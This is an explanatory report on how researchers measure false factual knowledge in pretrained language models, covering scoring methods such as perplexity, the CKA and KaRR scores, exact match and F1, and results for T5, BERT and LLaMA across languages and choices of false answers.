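# False factual knowledge in pretrained language models: how often models prefer or assert false facts, and how this is measured

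## Facts, probabilities and the scores used to compare them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it only to predict words in a very large collection of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. A model with no other training is called a pretrained model, or base model. (Chatbots are base models that have been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.) The model learns facts from this text. For example, it can give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" because the collection contains this sentence and many others that fit it. A model can learn a mistake in the same way, or mix up two rare facts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that nothing in the training algorithm enforces truth.

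Different methods of measuring how often pretrained models get facts wrong can give quite different results for the same model. Much depends on whether researchers look at the probability the model assigns to a sentence somebody else wrote or at a sentence the model itself produced.

### From tokens to sentences

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given opening, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the probabilities of each token coming next. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication, under what probability theory calls the chain rule:

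$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is below 1, so the product soon becomes tiny, and longer texts tend to get smaller probabilities whatever their content. Researchers mostly use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum.

The formula describes a causal model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, which predicts each token from the ones before it. A causal model generates text by adding one token at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different text.

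Masked models, of which BERT is the best known, fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. BERT's developers selected 15% of the tokens in each training text, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover them. Jurafsky and Martin stress that such models are not tools for generating running text, so a masked model can rank a false word above a true one but has little opportunity to assert anything. The chain rule also doesn't give a masked model a sentence probability. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) instead hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens. Hiding only one token at a time scores long names too high, because their visible pieces give away the hidden one, so *BEAR* also hides the later pieces of the same word. T5, which appears in some of the early work on false facts, combines the two designs, with one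 half reading a text with gaps in it and the other half writing out the missing words.

### Triples, templates and where the facts come from

Most tests start from a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). A template such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]" turns the triple into a sentence. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern with a test named LAMA. The test used one handwritten template per relation, left out the object and measured how highly each model ranked the right word for the gap.

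The triples usually come from Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. The version used in *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors* (Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues, 2025) holds 51 million triples. Wikidata contains errors, so any study that uses it will wrongly label a few answers as false. Many studies draw on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text expressing them. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), T-REx covers 11 million triples and 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, and its three matching methods were right 98%, 96% and 88% of the time on a test set. *FactNet* (2026) adds that T-REx is in English only and that false matches occur in sentences naming several entities. A false match means that the Wikipedia sentence may not state the fact, though the triple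 itself can still be true. This matters when a study assumes that the model's training text stated the fact.

Templates also introduce errors. "[X] is located in the [Y]" works when [Y] is "United States" but produces "the Japan" when [Y] is "Japan". One researcher on the distractor study checked 77 template sentences as critically as possible and found at least one small flaw of this sort in 45.5% of them, but no serious ones.

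### One example, scored several ways

Suppose a causal model is given the opening "The capital of France is" and assigns the next token a probability of 0.40 for "a", 0.30 for "Paris" and 0.05 for "Lyon", with the remaining 0.25 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. All numbers in this example are invented. The five tokens of the opening have a joint probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the model writes "a", the most likely tokens to follow are, in turn, "city", "of" and "contrasts", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The example ignores the full stop.

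| Ending | Probability of the ending | Log-probability of the sentence | Mean log-probability per token | Perplexity | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | −16.63 | −2.77 | 15.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | −18.42 | −3.07 | 21.54 | 0 | 0 |
| a city of contrasts | 0.0024 | −21.46 | −2.38 | 10.85 | 0 | 0 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the whole product, for Paris 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.30. Dividing it by the number of tokens (six for each city, nine for the last row) gives the mean. Perplexity is the same information in another form:

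$$\text{perplexity}=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Text has low perplexity when the model assigns high probability to its tokens on average.

The perplexity gap between the false statement and the true one is 21.54 − 15.98 = 5.56. If a researcher scores only the final token, since the opening is the same in both, the perplexities are 1/0.05 = 20 and 1/0.30 = 3.33, and the gap is 16.67 for the same model and the same fact. Gaps from two studies are comparable only if both scored the same stretch of text and divided it into the same tokens. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin advise against comparing it across models that divide text very differently.

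The ratio of the true object's probability to the false object's is steadier. It is 0.30/0.05 = 6, and it stays 6 for the whole sentences because the probability of their shared opening cancels out. A ratio below 1 means the model prefers the false fact. *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses a related measure, the CKA score, which compares the probability of the true object after the true relation with its average probability after contradictory relations.

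Checking only whether "Paris" has a high probability raises two problems. Somebody would have to decide how high is high enough, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that a model trained on questions and answers is more likely to continue with a name, whether right or wrong. A second invented model, trained on quizzes, might give "a" a probability of only 0.05, "Paris" 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.10. Its probability for the true answer is twice the first model's, but its ratio of Paris to Lyon is still 6. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about belief in *Defining Knowledge*. They tie belief to high confidence relative to the alternatives, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

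When the answers differ in length, even the ratio can depend on how the token probabilities are combined. If the first model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "Marseille" into three pieces with probabilities 0.04, 0.9 and 0.9, the whole name has a probability of 0.0324, about a ninth of that of Paris. But its mean log-probability per token is −1.14, compared with −1.20 for Paris, so the false answer scores higher. Wiland and colleagues add up the log-probabilities, while *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) takes the mean. The mean distorts the comparison less there, because the false statements are whole sentences that differ from the true one by a few words.

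Perplexity can be low for reasons unrelated to facts. In the last row of the table, "a city of contrasts" has the lowest perplexity of the three because each word is unsurprising after the one before, which has nothing to do with the capital of France. Among real models, Muhlgay and colleagues found that OPT-66B had a higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the much smaller GPT-J-6B, yet ranked true statements above false ones more often. A model's perplexity on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its factual knowledge. The perplexity gap is more informative because it compares a true statement with a false one in similar words.

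Exact match and F1 apply to a different object, the answer that the model writes. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind a widely used set of reading questions, defined both. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how far their words overlap. Before comparing, the version in *BOS Summary* (2026) converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision *P* is then the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

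$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with a value of 0 if no word is shared. Let the reference be "Paris" and the model's answer "the city of Paris". After the clean-up three words remain, one of them shared, so *P* = 1/3, *R* = 1 and F1 = 0.5. Exact match is 0, although the answer is true. In the other direction, "Mexico City" where the reference is "New York City" earns an F1 of 0.4 for being wrong. People lose points in this way too. When the *SQuAD* researchers scored one person's answers against those of others, the result was 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because of inessential words and seldom because of real disagreement.

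### Preferring, asserting and not answering

Under greedy decoding, the invented model writes "a", the most probable next token at 0.40, and goes on to "a city of contrasts". Its exact-match score is 0, even though it has asserted nothing false about the capital and gives Paris six times the probability of Lyon. The phrase "a city of contrasts" comes from Ammar Khodja and colleagues, who call this an out-of-subject continuation; it can also be called a "non-answer". Base models are prone to it because "The capital of France is" could open a travel article as easily as a quiz.

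If the program samples instead, it draws "Lyon" in about one run in twenty, and the model then makes a false assertion without having a false preference. If the two cities' probabilities were swapped, so that Lyon had 0.30 and Paris 0.05, the preference would be false, but greedy decoding would still produce the remark about contrasts, and the model would make no false assertion. As *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) explains, decoding makes locally optimal choices, so a model can write a wrong answer while giving a correct one a higher probability, or the other way round.

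The difference between failing to match the reference answer and asserting a falsehood matters most when exact-match scores are low. If a base model scores 2%, the other 98% of its outputs will include some non-answers, some true answers in different words and some true answers that the reference omits. Wiland and colleagues give the example of Germany's neighbours, where a test that expects "Poland" counts "Denmark" as an error. Somebody has to sort the outputs marked wrong to find the rate of false assertion.

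*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes a model that answers "London" when asked for the capital of France from one that judges the statement "The capital of France is London" to be correct.

### Chance level

A false rate should be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. With one true statement and one false alternative, guessing is right 50% of the time. Muhlgay and colleagues set three false completions against each true one and require the model to rank the true one first, so guessing is right 25% of the time and the false rate at chance is 75%. In general, if the true statement must rank above all *n* false alternatives, the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 1). Gekhman and colleagues instead count the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the model ranks the correct answer higher, and chance on that score is 50% however many wrong answers there are. A score of 55% is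 therefore more than double the chance level on Muhlgay and colleagues' test but only slightly above it on Gekhman and colleagues' measure.

These figures also assume that researchers chose the false alternatives without looking at the model's probabilities. If they instead pick the false alternative to which the model gives the highest probability, a model with no knowledge of the facts will score far below 50%.

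On open questions, guessing scores close to zero unless some answers are correct much more often than others. Wiland and colleagues found that Antarctica is the answer for 72% of the T-REx facts about which continent a place is on, because of its many small islands. A program that always printed "Antarctica" would score higher than many real models on that relation. Wiland and colleagues built their own test so that each possible answer to a relation is correct equally often.

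In this report, a model "knows" a fact only in the sense that it passes the test under discussion, such as ranking the true statement first or writing the right answer. The criteria differ between studies. Petroni and colleagues require one correctly filled gap, Ammar Khodja and colleagues require the model to prefer the correct answer to plausible wrong ones, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) requires correct answers across a range of equivalent questions.

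## True relations against contradictory ones: the test of T5 models

In 2022 Dong and colleagues reported that pretrained language models had stored nearly half of a random sample of facts incorrectly. They tested two sizes of T5 on facts from T-REx because they wanted to find and repair a model's mistakes without retraining the whole model. The "nearly half" figure is hard to interpret because it depends on an unusual kind of false alternative, and because other results in the same table seem at first to contradict it.

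### The CKA score

A test can turn a true statement into a false one by changing the object, so that "Lyon" competes with "Paris". Dong and colleagues left the subject and the object alone and changed the relation. For a fact with subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*, their score for a model *M* is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_M(s,r,o)=\frac{P_M(o\mid s,r)+\alpha}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[P_M(o\mid s,r')\right]+\alpha}$$

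The denominator averages over several contradictory relations *r*′, and α is a smoothing constant. Dong and colleagues illustrate the calculation with Barack Obama's birthplace. "Hawaii" has a probability of 0.09 after "Obama was born in", and probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 after openings about where he died, worked and got married. The average of the last three is 0.0133, so with α = 0 the score is 6.75.

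A positive α keeps the score from becoming very large when the denominator is close to zero. With α = 0.01, for example, the Obama score falls to 4.29. But smoothing can't move a score from one side of 1 to the other, because adding the same amount to the numerator and denominator doesn't change which is larger.

The true templates came from LAMA. The researchers wrote three contradictory templates by hand for each relation, and tried to make each one contradict the true relation while calling for the same type of object. For example, they paired "[X] is the subclass of [Y]" with "[X] is the parent class of [Y]". They chose to change relations rather than objects because there are far fewer relations than entities, so the same three templates can be used for every fact that shares a relation. A fact with a score below 1 counts as false, and the false rate is the share of such facts.

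### Many right answers and frequent companions

Dong and colleagues designed the score to fix two problems with ranking tests like LAMA. One is that many questions have several right answers, as in Wiland and colleagues' example of Germany's neighbours. For "Germany shares border with", the model's top three guesses were France, Russia and Austria, which counts as an error if the test expects "Czech Republic". The CKA score for "Czech Republic" was 4.45, a clear pass, and calculating it didn't require a list of Germany's other neighbours.

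The ranking test's other fault is that a word can rank first merely because it often appears near the subject in the training text. The paper's example is Adi Shankara, an eighth-century Hindu philosopher. The model ranked "Hindu" first after "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the", so it passed the test. But it also ranked "Hindu" first after "Adi Shankara is against the", where its third guess, "Buddhist", would have been a better answer because Shankara argued against Buddhist schools.

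The CKA score for this fact was 0.98, which means "Hindu" was slightly less probable after the true relation than after the contradictory ones on average, so the fact counts as false. The paper doesn't give the underlying probabilities, but 0.49 after the true relation and an average of 0.50 after the contradictory ones would produce that score. Because the subject's name appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the effect of its frequent appearance beside "Hindu" largely cancels out.

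It is harder to say what the model got wrong. It gave the right religion when prompted for one, and it didn't favour any other. Nor does the score establish that the model prefers "Adi Shankara is against the Hindu religion" to the true sentence. Unlike the Paris and Lyon sentences, these two have different openings, and the CKA score leaves out the probabilities of the openings. If a causal model made "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the" twice as probable as "Adi Shankara is against the", and "Hindu" 0.98 times as probable after the first opening as after the second, the true sentence would still be almost twice as probable as the false one. A score below 1 is weaker evidence than a false preference, because it means only that the true relation didn't make the object more probable than the other relations did on average.

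The example also fell 2% short of the threshold. Dong and colleagues write that one would usually set the threshold below 1, but they used 1 for their published rates. With a threshold of 0.95, the model would have passed on this fact.

### The results for T5-base

Dong and colleagues drew samples of 100 and 1,000 facts. These are the results for T5-base, which has 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), before any repair:

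| Measure | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| False rate (relation changed) | 48.10% | 51.34% |
| Perplexity, true entity | 87.21 | 90.61 |
| Perplexity, false entity of the same type | 219.18 | 208.90 |
| Exact match | 0.63% | 0.94% |
| F1 | 7.48% | 6.51% |

The larger T5 model did slightly better on the false rate.

The two measures in the table use different contrasts. For the false rate, the researchers changed the relation and kept the object. For the perplexity test, they kept the relation and replaced the missing entity with a false one of the same type, as if "Texas" took the place of "Hawaii" in "Obama is native to Hawaii". On 100 facts, T5-base had a perplexity of 87.21 for the true entity and 219.18 for the false one, a gap of 131.97. These figures correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 1.1% per token for the true entity and 0.5% for the false one. T5-base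 therefore favoured the true entity by a factor of about 2.5 per token on the perplexity test, but it failed on roughly half of the items in the CKA test.

These results are compatible, because a model may respond to a wrong place name and hardly at all to a wrong verb. Even if both tests had used the same contrast, the average could favour the truth while the model preferred the false version of half the facts, because large margins on some facts can outweigh small failures on others. Suppose that a test has ten facts with one-token answers. On five of them the true entity is 12.5 times as probable as the false one, and on the other five the false entity is twice as probable as the true one. The false rate is 50%, but the perplexity on the false entities is 2.5 times the perplexity on the true ones, because the geometric average of the ten ratios is √(12.5/2) = 2.5. Dong and colleagues published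 the averages but not the share of items on which the true entity beat its replacement, so their perplexity figures can't be converted into a false rate for changed entities.

Even a model with no factual knowledge can show a perplexity gap. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, found that the right answer in LAMA is London in 59 cases, Moscow in 13 and Baku in 4. A model that ignored the subject of every sentence and gave these three cities probabilities in proportion to their counts would have a perplexity of 1.9 on the true answers. Replacing each true answer with one of the other two cities at random would raise the perplexity to 8.6, because the replacements are usually rarer than the originals. The model would appear to favour the truth by a factor of 4.5 without using any information about the subjects.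 T5-base's factor of 2.5 could partly have the same cause, depending on how common the replacement entities were.

### One exact match in 158

The researchers tested some facts in more than one wording, which is why the exact-match score on 100 facts can be 0.63%, when one fact in 100 would be 1%. Every false rate and exact-match score in their main results for 100 facts equals a whole number of items out of 158. The false rate of 48.10% is 76 items, and the exact-match score of 0.63% is one. The results for 1,000 facts fit a total of 1,492 items, with 766 counted as false and 14 exact matches.

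Neither false rate is statistically distinguishable from 50%. The sampling error is about 8 percentage points in either direction for the 48.10%, which comes from the smaller sample, and about 2.5 points for the larger sample. Both errors are somewhat larger if different wordings of the same fact tend to succeed or fail together.

The test was a poor fit for T5 in several ways, so the score of one right answer in 158 may understate what the model knows. Some items hid the subject instead of the object. In one example from the paper, the model has to fill in who "was native to Hawaii", and only "Obama" counts as correct, although the name of anyone born there would make the sentence true. Another example has the clumsy wording "Obama is a/an [gap]-born person".

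T5's output format may have lowered its score further. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) explains that T5 learned to separate the missing words with special markers and to start every target text with one. A version of T5 with no other training has never had to produce an ordinary sentence. A scoring program that keeps whatever the model writes after the missing words will reject a right answer.

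Kazemi and colleagues dealt with this by discarding everything after the second marker. They used LAMA's templates, hid only the object, and gave T5 no further training. Averaged over relations, the smallest T5 1.1 model (60 million parameters) gave the expected answer for 18.4% of the facts, and the largest (11 billion) for 35.2%. T5-base is between them in size. The comparison isn't exact, because T5 1.1 is a revised version and the facts differ, but it is hard to believe that a model of this family really recalls fewer than one fact in a hundred.

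The F1 scores support the same conclusion. The single exact match accounts for 0.63 of the 7.48 points, so the rest must come from answers that share some words with the reference. If each of those answers scored 0.5, as "the city of Paris" does against "Paris", there would be about 22 of them. Some could be right answers with extra words, and others could be wrong answers that share a word with the reference.

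### How a model that ignored the relation would score

Dong and colleagues don't give a chance level for the false rate, but one can be derived. If a model ignored the meaning of the relation, its probability for "Hindu" would depend only on the name Adi Shankara and on accidents of wording, so one phrasing might yield 0.04 and another 0.07. (Without such accidents, all the probabilities would be equal, every score would be exactly 1 and no fact would count as false.) If there were one contradictory template, and the accidents were as likely to favour it as the true one, the model would fail on 50% of the facts.

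With three contradictory templates, the true statement must have a higher probability than their mean. The false rate stays at 50% if the accidental variation is symmetric around its average. Small probabilities rarely vary symmetrically, because they tend to differ by factors, and a few are much larger than the rest. One large value can raise the mean above most of the values. If the three contradictory openings give the object probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, their mean is 0.11. A true opening that gives it 0.09 is higher than two of the three, but its score is only 0.09/0.11, or 0.82.

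If the four probabilities are drawn independently from an exponential distribution, a common model of skewed quantities, the false rate is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. The rate rises as the probabilities become more uneven. It cannot exceed 75%, because the true statement has the highest of the four probabilities in one case out of four, and it then always beats the mean of the other three. In the remaining cases, it loses every time if the largest probability is always more than three times the next largest, since the mean of three probabilities is at least a third of the largest one.

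A model that ignored relations would therefore have a false rate between 50% and 75%, if the wordings were equally favourable. T5-base's rates of 48.10% and 51.34% are near the bottom of this range. They could come from a model that has learned about half of the facts and mislearned the rest, or just as well from one that responds only weakly to relations and has few definite errors to repair.

Other models of that period responded weakly to negation. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences and compared the predictions with those for the original sentences. On the T-REx relations where many subjects can share an object, BERT-base gave the same top word for 52.1% of the pairs and BERT-large for 45.0%. In one case, BERT-large's log-probability for "Plato" rose from −1.5 in "Platonism is named after" to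 −0.24 in "Platonism is not named after". If the negated sentence were the only alternative, the fact would have a CKA score well below 1, even though BERT-large completed the true sentence correctly. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from BERT rather than T5 and negation is only one way of contradicting a relation.

Newer models react to such changes much more reliably. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. Adding the negation shifted the odds toward the newly correct answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs, so a CKA-style test of these models would probably produce a false rate far below T5's. But the shift was often too small to put the correct answer ahead. On the negated prompts, the models scored it above the wrong one only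 45% to 58% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%), and they produced sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the subject matter. Switching off some of this attention raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%.

Instruction-tuned models also show this weakness in the answers they write. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, a set of questions and then the same questions with a negation. When the original answer had been right, the models repeated it in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. In the open-weight models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident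 of the original answer, so learning a fact well can lead a model to make a false assertion when the question is negated.

### Templates that do not contradict

The chance level above assumes that the four wordings favour the object equally, but often they don't. Facts with the same relation share templates, so one badly chosen set can distort the results for all of those facts.

In their appendix, Dong and colleagues give the example of the relation "native language". The true template was "The native language of [X] is [Y]", and the three templates meant to contradict it said that the person could not speak the language, had learned it, or was teaching it. The mean score over 1,000 facts was 13.92, which the researchers considered far too high. They explained that people learn and teach many things besides languages. After "is teaching", the probability is spread over subjects such as mathematics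 and music as well as languages, so the score's denominator is small.

A model could score high on this test by learning only that a language name follows "The native language of [X] is", without learning any person's native language. Suppose it gives "French" a probability of 0.10 after that opening and 0.01 after each of the other openings, whoever [X] is. The true claim about each French speaker in the test would then score 10, but so would the false claim that a Polish speaker's native language is French, if the test included it.

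Templates can also push the score too low. A native speaker of French may well have learned and taught French, so two of the three alternatives can be true. In the Obama example, people can likewise work, marry or die where they were born. If somebody was born and died in Berlin, a model that has learned both facts will give "Berlin" a high probability after either opening. Its score for the birthplace may then fall below 1 because it has also learned the place of death, and the test will record an error.

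Some of the underlying facts were faulty too. In *Polyglot or Not?*, Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023) combined Dong and colleagues' data with a second collection, for a total of 33,870 items. They removed 3,088 items because the sentence already contained the answer. They also dropped whole relations for consistent inaccuracies, including citizenship (1,427 items) and sister cities (610), and flagged another 227 errors by hand. Not all of these items came from Dong and colleagues' data. Sentences that contain the answer distort the CKA score less than exact match, because the answer is usually in the subject's name, which raises its probability after both true and contradictory relations.

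The claim that nearly half of the facts were "stored incorrectly" is too strong. Dong and colleagues showed that in 76 of 158 items (48.10%), T5-base gave the right object a lower probability after the true relation than its average probability after three hand-written alternatives. Some of these items may well reflect wrong facts in the model, but the score can't distinguish them from cases where the model ignored the relation, an alternative was also true, or the wording happened to be unfavourable. The score also doesn't show what the model would have answered instead, so 48.10% isn't an estimate of how often T5-base would make a false assertion.

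### Repairing the facts as a check on the measure

If the CKA score measures factual knowledge, teaching a model the tested facts should improve its score. To teach T5-base the 100 tested facts, Dong and colleagues attached a small network to the last layer of its decoder, the half of the model that generates the output. They froze the original parameters and trained only the roughly 100,000 new ones on true sentences stating the facts in various wordings. They then evaluated the model on wordings that had not appeared in training.

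The false rate fell from 48.10% to 17.09%, while exact match rose from 0.63% to 81.65%. Perplexity fell to 1.22 on the true entities and rose above 1,000 on the false ones. Training all 220 million parameters on the same sentences did a little better, with a false rate of 13.29% and an exact match of 87.34%. (Dong and colleagues' code page describes the first improvement as a reduction of 31.01%. That is the difference in percentage points, and the rate itself fell by almost two thirds.)

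All the measures moved in the expected direction, so the false rate does respond to learning. Exact match jumped partly because the training also taught the model what kind of answer to write and when to stop, which T5-base may have lacked as much as the facts.

The remaining 17.09% corresponds to 27 items, in a model that by then gave the true entities an average probability of about 82% per token. An item with a typical probability scores below 1 only if the object is even more probable after the contradictory relations. The training sentences were all true, so they did not penalise the model for writing "Hawaii" after any sentence about Obama with a place missing. For some of the 27 items, the model had probably learned to complete the fact without learning to distinguish the relation.

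In a further experiment, the researchers repaired T5's knowledge of facts related to questions it had answered wrongly, then trained it to answer questions. It got 10.77% of those questions right in one dataset and 6.78% in another. These gains are modest, but the repaired facts only had to mention an entity from the question and often didn't contain the answer.

### From false relations to false objects

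Because filling templates produces artificial sentences, Dong and colleagues also asked three people to write out 50 facts, each with one true sentence and three false ones. This time the false sentences kept the relation and changed the object. The repair reduced the false rate on these sentences by 35.61%. The paper doesn't report the rate before or after the repair, so the rate for false objects can't be compared with the 48.10% for false relations.

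A year later the same first author helped to replace the three hand-written alternatives with something broader. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, introduced a score called KaRR:

$$\mathrm{KaRR}(s,r,o)=\sqrt{\frac{P(o\mid s,r)}{P(o\mid s)}\cdot\frac{P(o\mid s,r)}{P(o\mid r)}}$$

The first fraction compares the probability of the object after the true relation with its average over many possible relations, so one oddly worded template matters less. The second compares the object's probability after the true subject with its average over many possible subjects. For example, it compares the probability of "playwright" after "Shakespeare worked as a" with its probability after the same words about Dante or Thomas Edison. This deals with the native-language problem, because the second fraction doesn't raise a model's score if the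 model gives "French" the same probability for everybody. KaRR also adds up the probabilities of different names for the same thing, such as "playwright" and "dramatist".

On 410 facts, KaRR correlated more strongly with human assessments of the models than LAMA's top-answer test did (rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.17). The comparison didn't include the original CKA score. Schott and colleagues made a simpler change to CKA, keeping its ratio and threshold of 1 but swapping the object instead of the relation.

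## True answers against false answers of the same kind

Schott and colleagues made the CKA score easier to interpret by swapping the object instead of the relation. The true and false sentences now begin with the same words, so a model that gives "Italy" a higher probability than "France" after "Paris is the capital of" prefers the false answer to the true one.

The drawback is that the false rate depends heavily on which false answers researchers choose. For one small English model, replacing random false answers with carefully chosen ones raised the false rate from 31.2% to 44.8%, although the 500 facts and the sentences stayed the same.

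### Schott and colleagues' version of the CKA score

The formula from 2023 differs from the original mainly in its denominator, which is now the average probability of *k* false objects, numbered from 1 to *k*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(o\mid s,r)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(o'_i\mid s,r)}$$

A score above 1 still counts as correct, and Schott and colleagues use 50%, the chance level with one false object, as their baseline. Some items have several false objects, and the true one only needs a higher probability than their average, so a model can pass while preferring one of the false answers. For example, if "France" has a probability of 0.10 and two false countries have 0.15 and 0.01, the score is 0.10/0.08 = 1.25.

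Because models use different tokenizers, the researchers compared only the first token of each answer. "New York" and "New Delhi" would therefore tie with a score of exactly 1, which counts as an error. A true answer like "The Hague" could win just because "the" is so common in English, so the researchers deleted 73 items in which an answer started with "the". They also deleted sentences that contained the answer, such as "Porsche Panamera is developed by", where a model can choose "Porsche" over "BMW" by copying.

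The cleaned English set had 26,254 facts. BERT, with 110 million parameters, failed on 27.40% of them. T5-base is twice as large, and it failed on 48.10% of the items when Dong and colleagues changed the relation. The two sets of facts overlap only in part and the models differ in design, but the gap fits the earlier suspicion that models of that time responded more to a wrong name than to a wrong verb. (A later section compares the 24 models in the English test by size.)

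### The same test in 20 languages

Schott and colleagues ran the English facts through Google Translate to get versions in 19 other languages, for a total of 303,000 items. They kept only sentences that end with the object, so the number of items varies a lot, and a fact appears in 12 of the 20 languages on average. The best of the five models in this test was LLaMA-33B, a base model that Meta released in 2023. These are some of its results:

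| Language | Script | Items | Correct | False rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 26,254 | 89.40% | 10.60% |
| German | Latin | 16,287 | 85.74% | 14.26% |
| French | Latin | 18,395 | 84.18% | 15.82% |
| Polish | Latin | 9,484 | 77.50% | 22.50% |
| Croatian | Latin | 7,358 | 76.69% | 23.31% |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 7,918 | 73.00% | 27.00% |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | 20,577 | 72.50% | 27.50% |
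| Russian | Cyrillic | 3,289 | 69.72% | 30.28% |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 5,426 | 60.01% | 39.99% |

The four languages written in Cyrillic script have the lowest scores of the 20. Averaged over all 20 languages, LLaMA-33B got 79.31% right, and the other four models scored between 52.51% and 62.00%, not far above guessing.

LLaMA-33B's scores in Croatian and Serbian are almost 17 points apart, even though speakers of the two languages understand each other easily. The two sets contain different facts, but the Cyrillic script of the Serbian set probably explains more of the gap. A tokenizer built mainly for Latin script may split a Cyrillic name into fragments of one or two letters, so that the first token gives little information about which name follows. The fourfold difference in error rate between Serbian and English is therefore not good evidence that the model has learned four times as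 many falsehoods in Serbian.

Schott and colleagues point to the training text instead. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages in each of 15 languages and counted how many different subjects from the test a page mentioned on average. This average correlated with LLaMA-33B's accuracy at 0.78. But it was nearly the same for Croatian (0.60) and Russian (0.58), and Russian Wikipedia had more than eight times as many articles. The amount of text therefore doesn't explain why the model scored 7 points higher in Croatian than in Russian.

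### Four ways to find a false answer

Ammar Khodja and colleagues studied the choice of false answer itself. They compare answers by their plausibility, which adds up the probabilities of all the names an entity has:

$$\mathrm{Pl}(o\mid c)=\sum_{\lambda\in\Lambda(o)}P(\lambda+\text{end}\mid c)$$

Here *c* is the opening, Λ(*o*) is the set of names that Wikidata lists for the object, and "end" is a token that closes the sentence. Without this token, the probability of "Washington" would include that of "Washington Irving". Entities in their version of Wikidata have 1.34 names on average, so the sum often has a single term.

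A false answer must be of the same type as the true one (a city for a city, a person for a person), share no name with it, and not also be correct according to Wikidata. When a question has several right answers, such as which countries border Germany, the last condition keeps any of them from being used as a false answer, provided that Wikidata lists them all.

The researchers then check whether the true answer is more plausible than each of *n* false ones. Avg@*n* is the share of these comparisons that the true answer wins, and Min@*n* is 1 if it wins all of them and 0 otherwise. If a true answer beats nine of ten false ones, its Avg@10 is 0.9 and its Min@10 is 0. If a test uses several wordings of a fact, the scores are averages over the wordings.

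Their example is the fact (USA, president, Donald Trump), which was true on 4 January 2021, the date of their copy of Wikidata. They looked for false answers in four ways:

- **Random.** Draw any entity of the right type. For this fact, the draw included Hugo Heermann, a German violinist, and the racing driver Joseph Siffert.
- **Semantic.** Describe every entity by its entries in Wikidata, give rare entries more weight than common ones, and take the entities whose descriptions are most similar to that of the true answer. The top four for Trump were his children Barron, Donald Jr., Ivanka and Eric. Barack Obama came thirteenth.
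- **Temporal.** Put answers that used to be correct at the top of the semantic list. It then began with Obama, George W. Bush and Bill Clinton.
- **Model-specific.** Search for the false answers that the tested model itself finds most plausible. The search builds names token by token, keeps the *n* most probable beginnings at each step, and allows only tokens that can still lead to the name of an entity of the right type. For Pythia-12B, it returned Obama, Bush and John F. Kennedy, and further down Kim Jong-un and the swimmer Michael Phelps.

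The semantic and temporal lists are the same for every model, but the model-specific list varies, so two models with the same score may have been tested on different false answers.

### How much the choice matters

Ammar Khodja and colleagues applied Min@*n* to Pythia-6.9B, a base model, with 1,000 Wikidata facts of varying popularity. Scores were highest with random false answers, clearly lower with semantic ones, and lowest with model-specific ones. With the model-specific search, the first false answer beat the true one about 60% of the time. With 100 false answers, the true answer beat all of them for about 35% of the facts.

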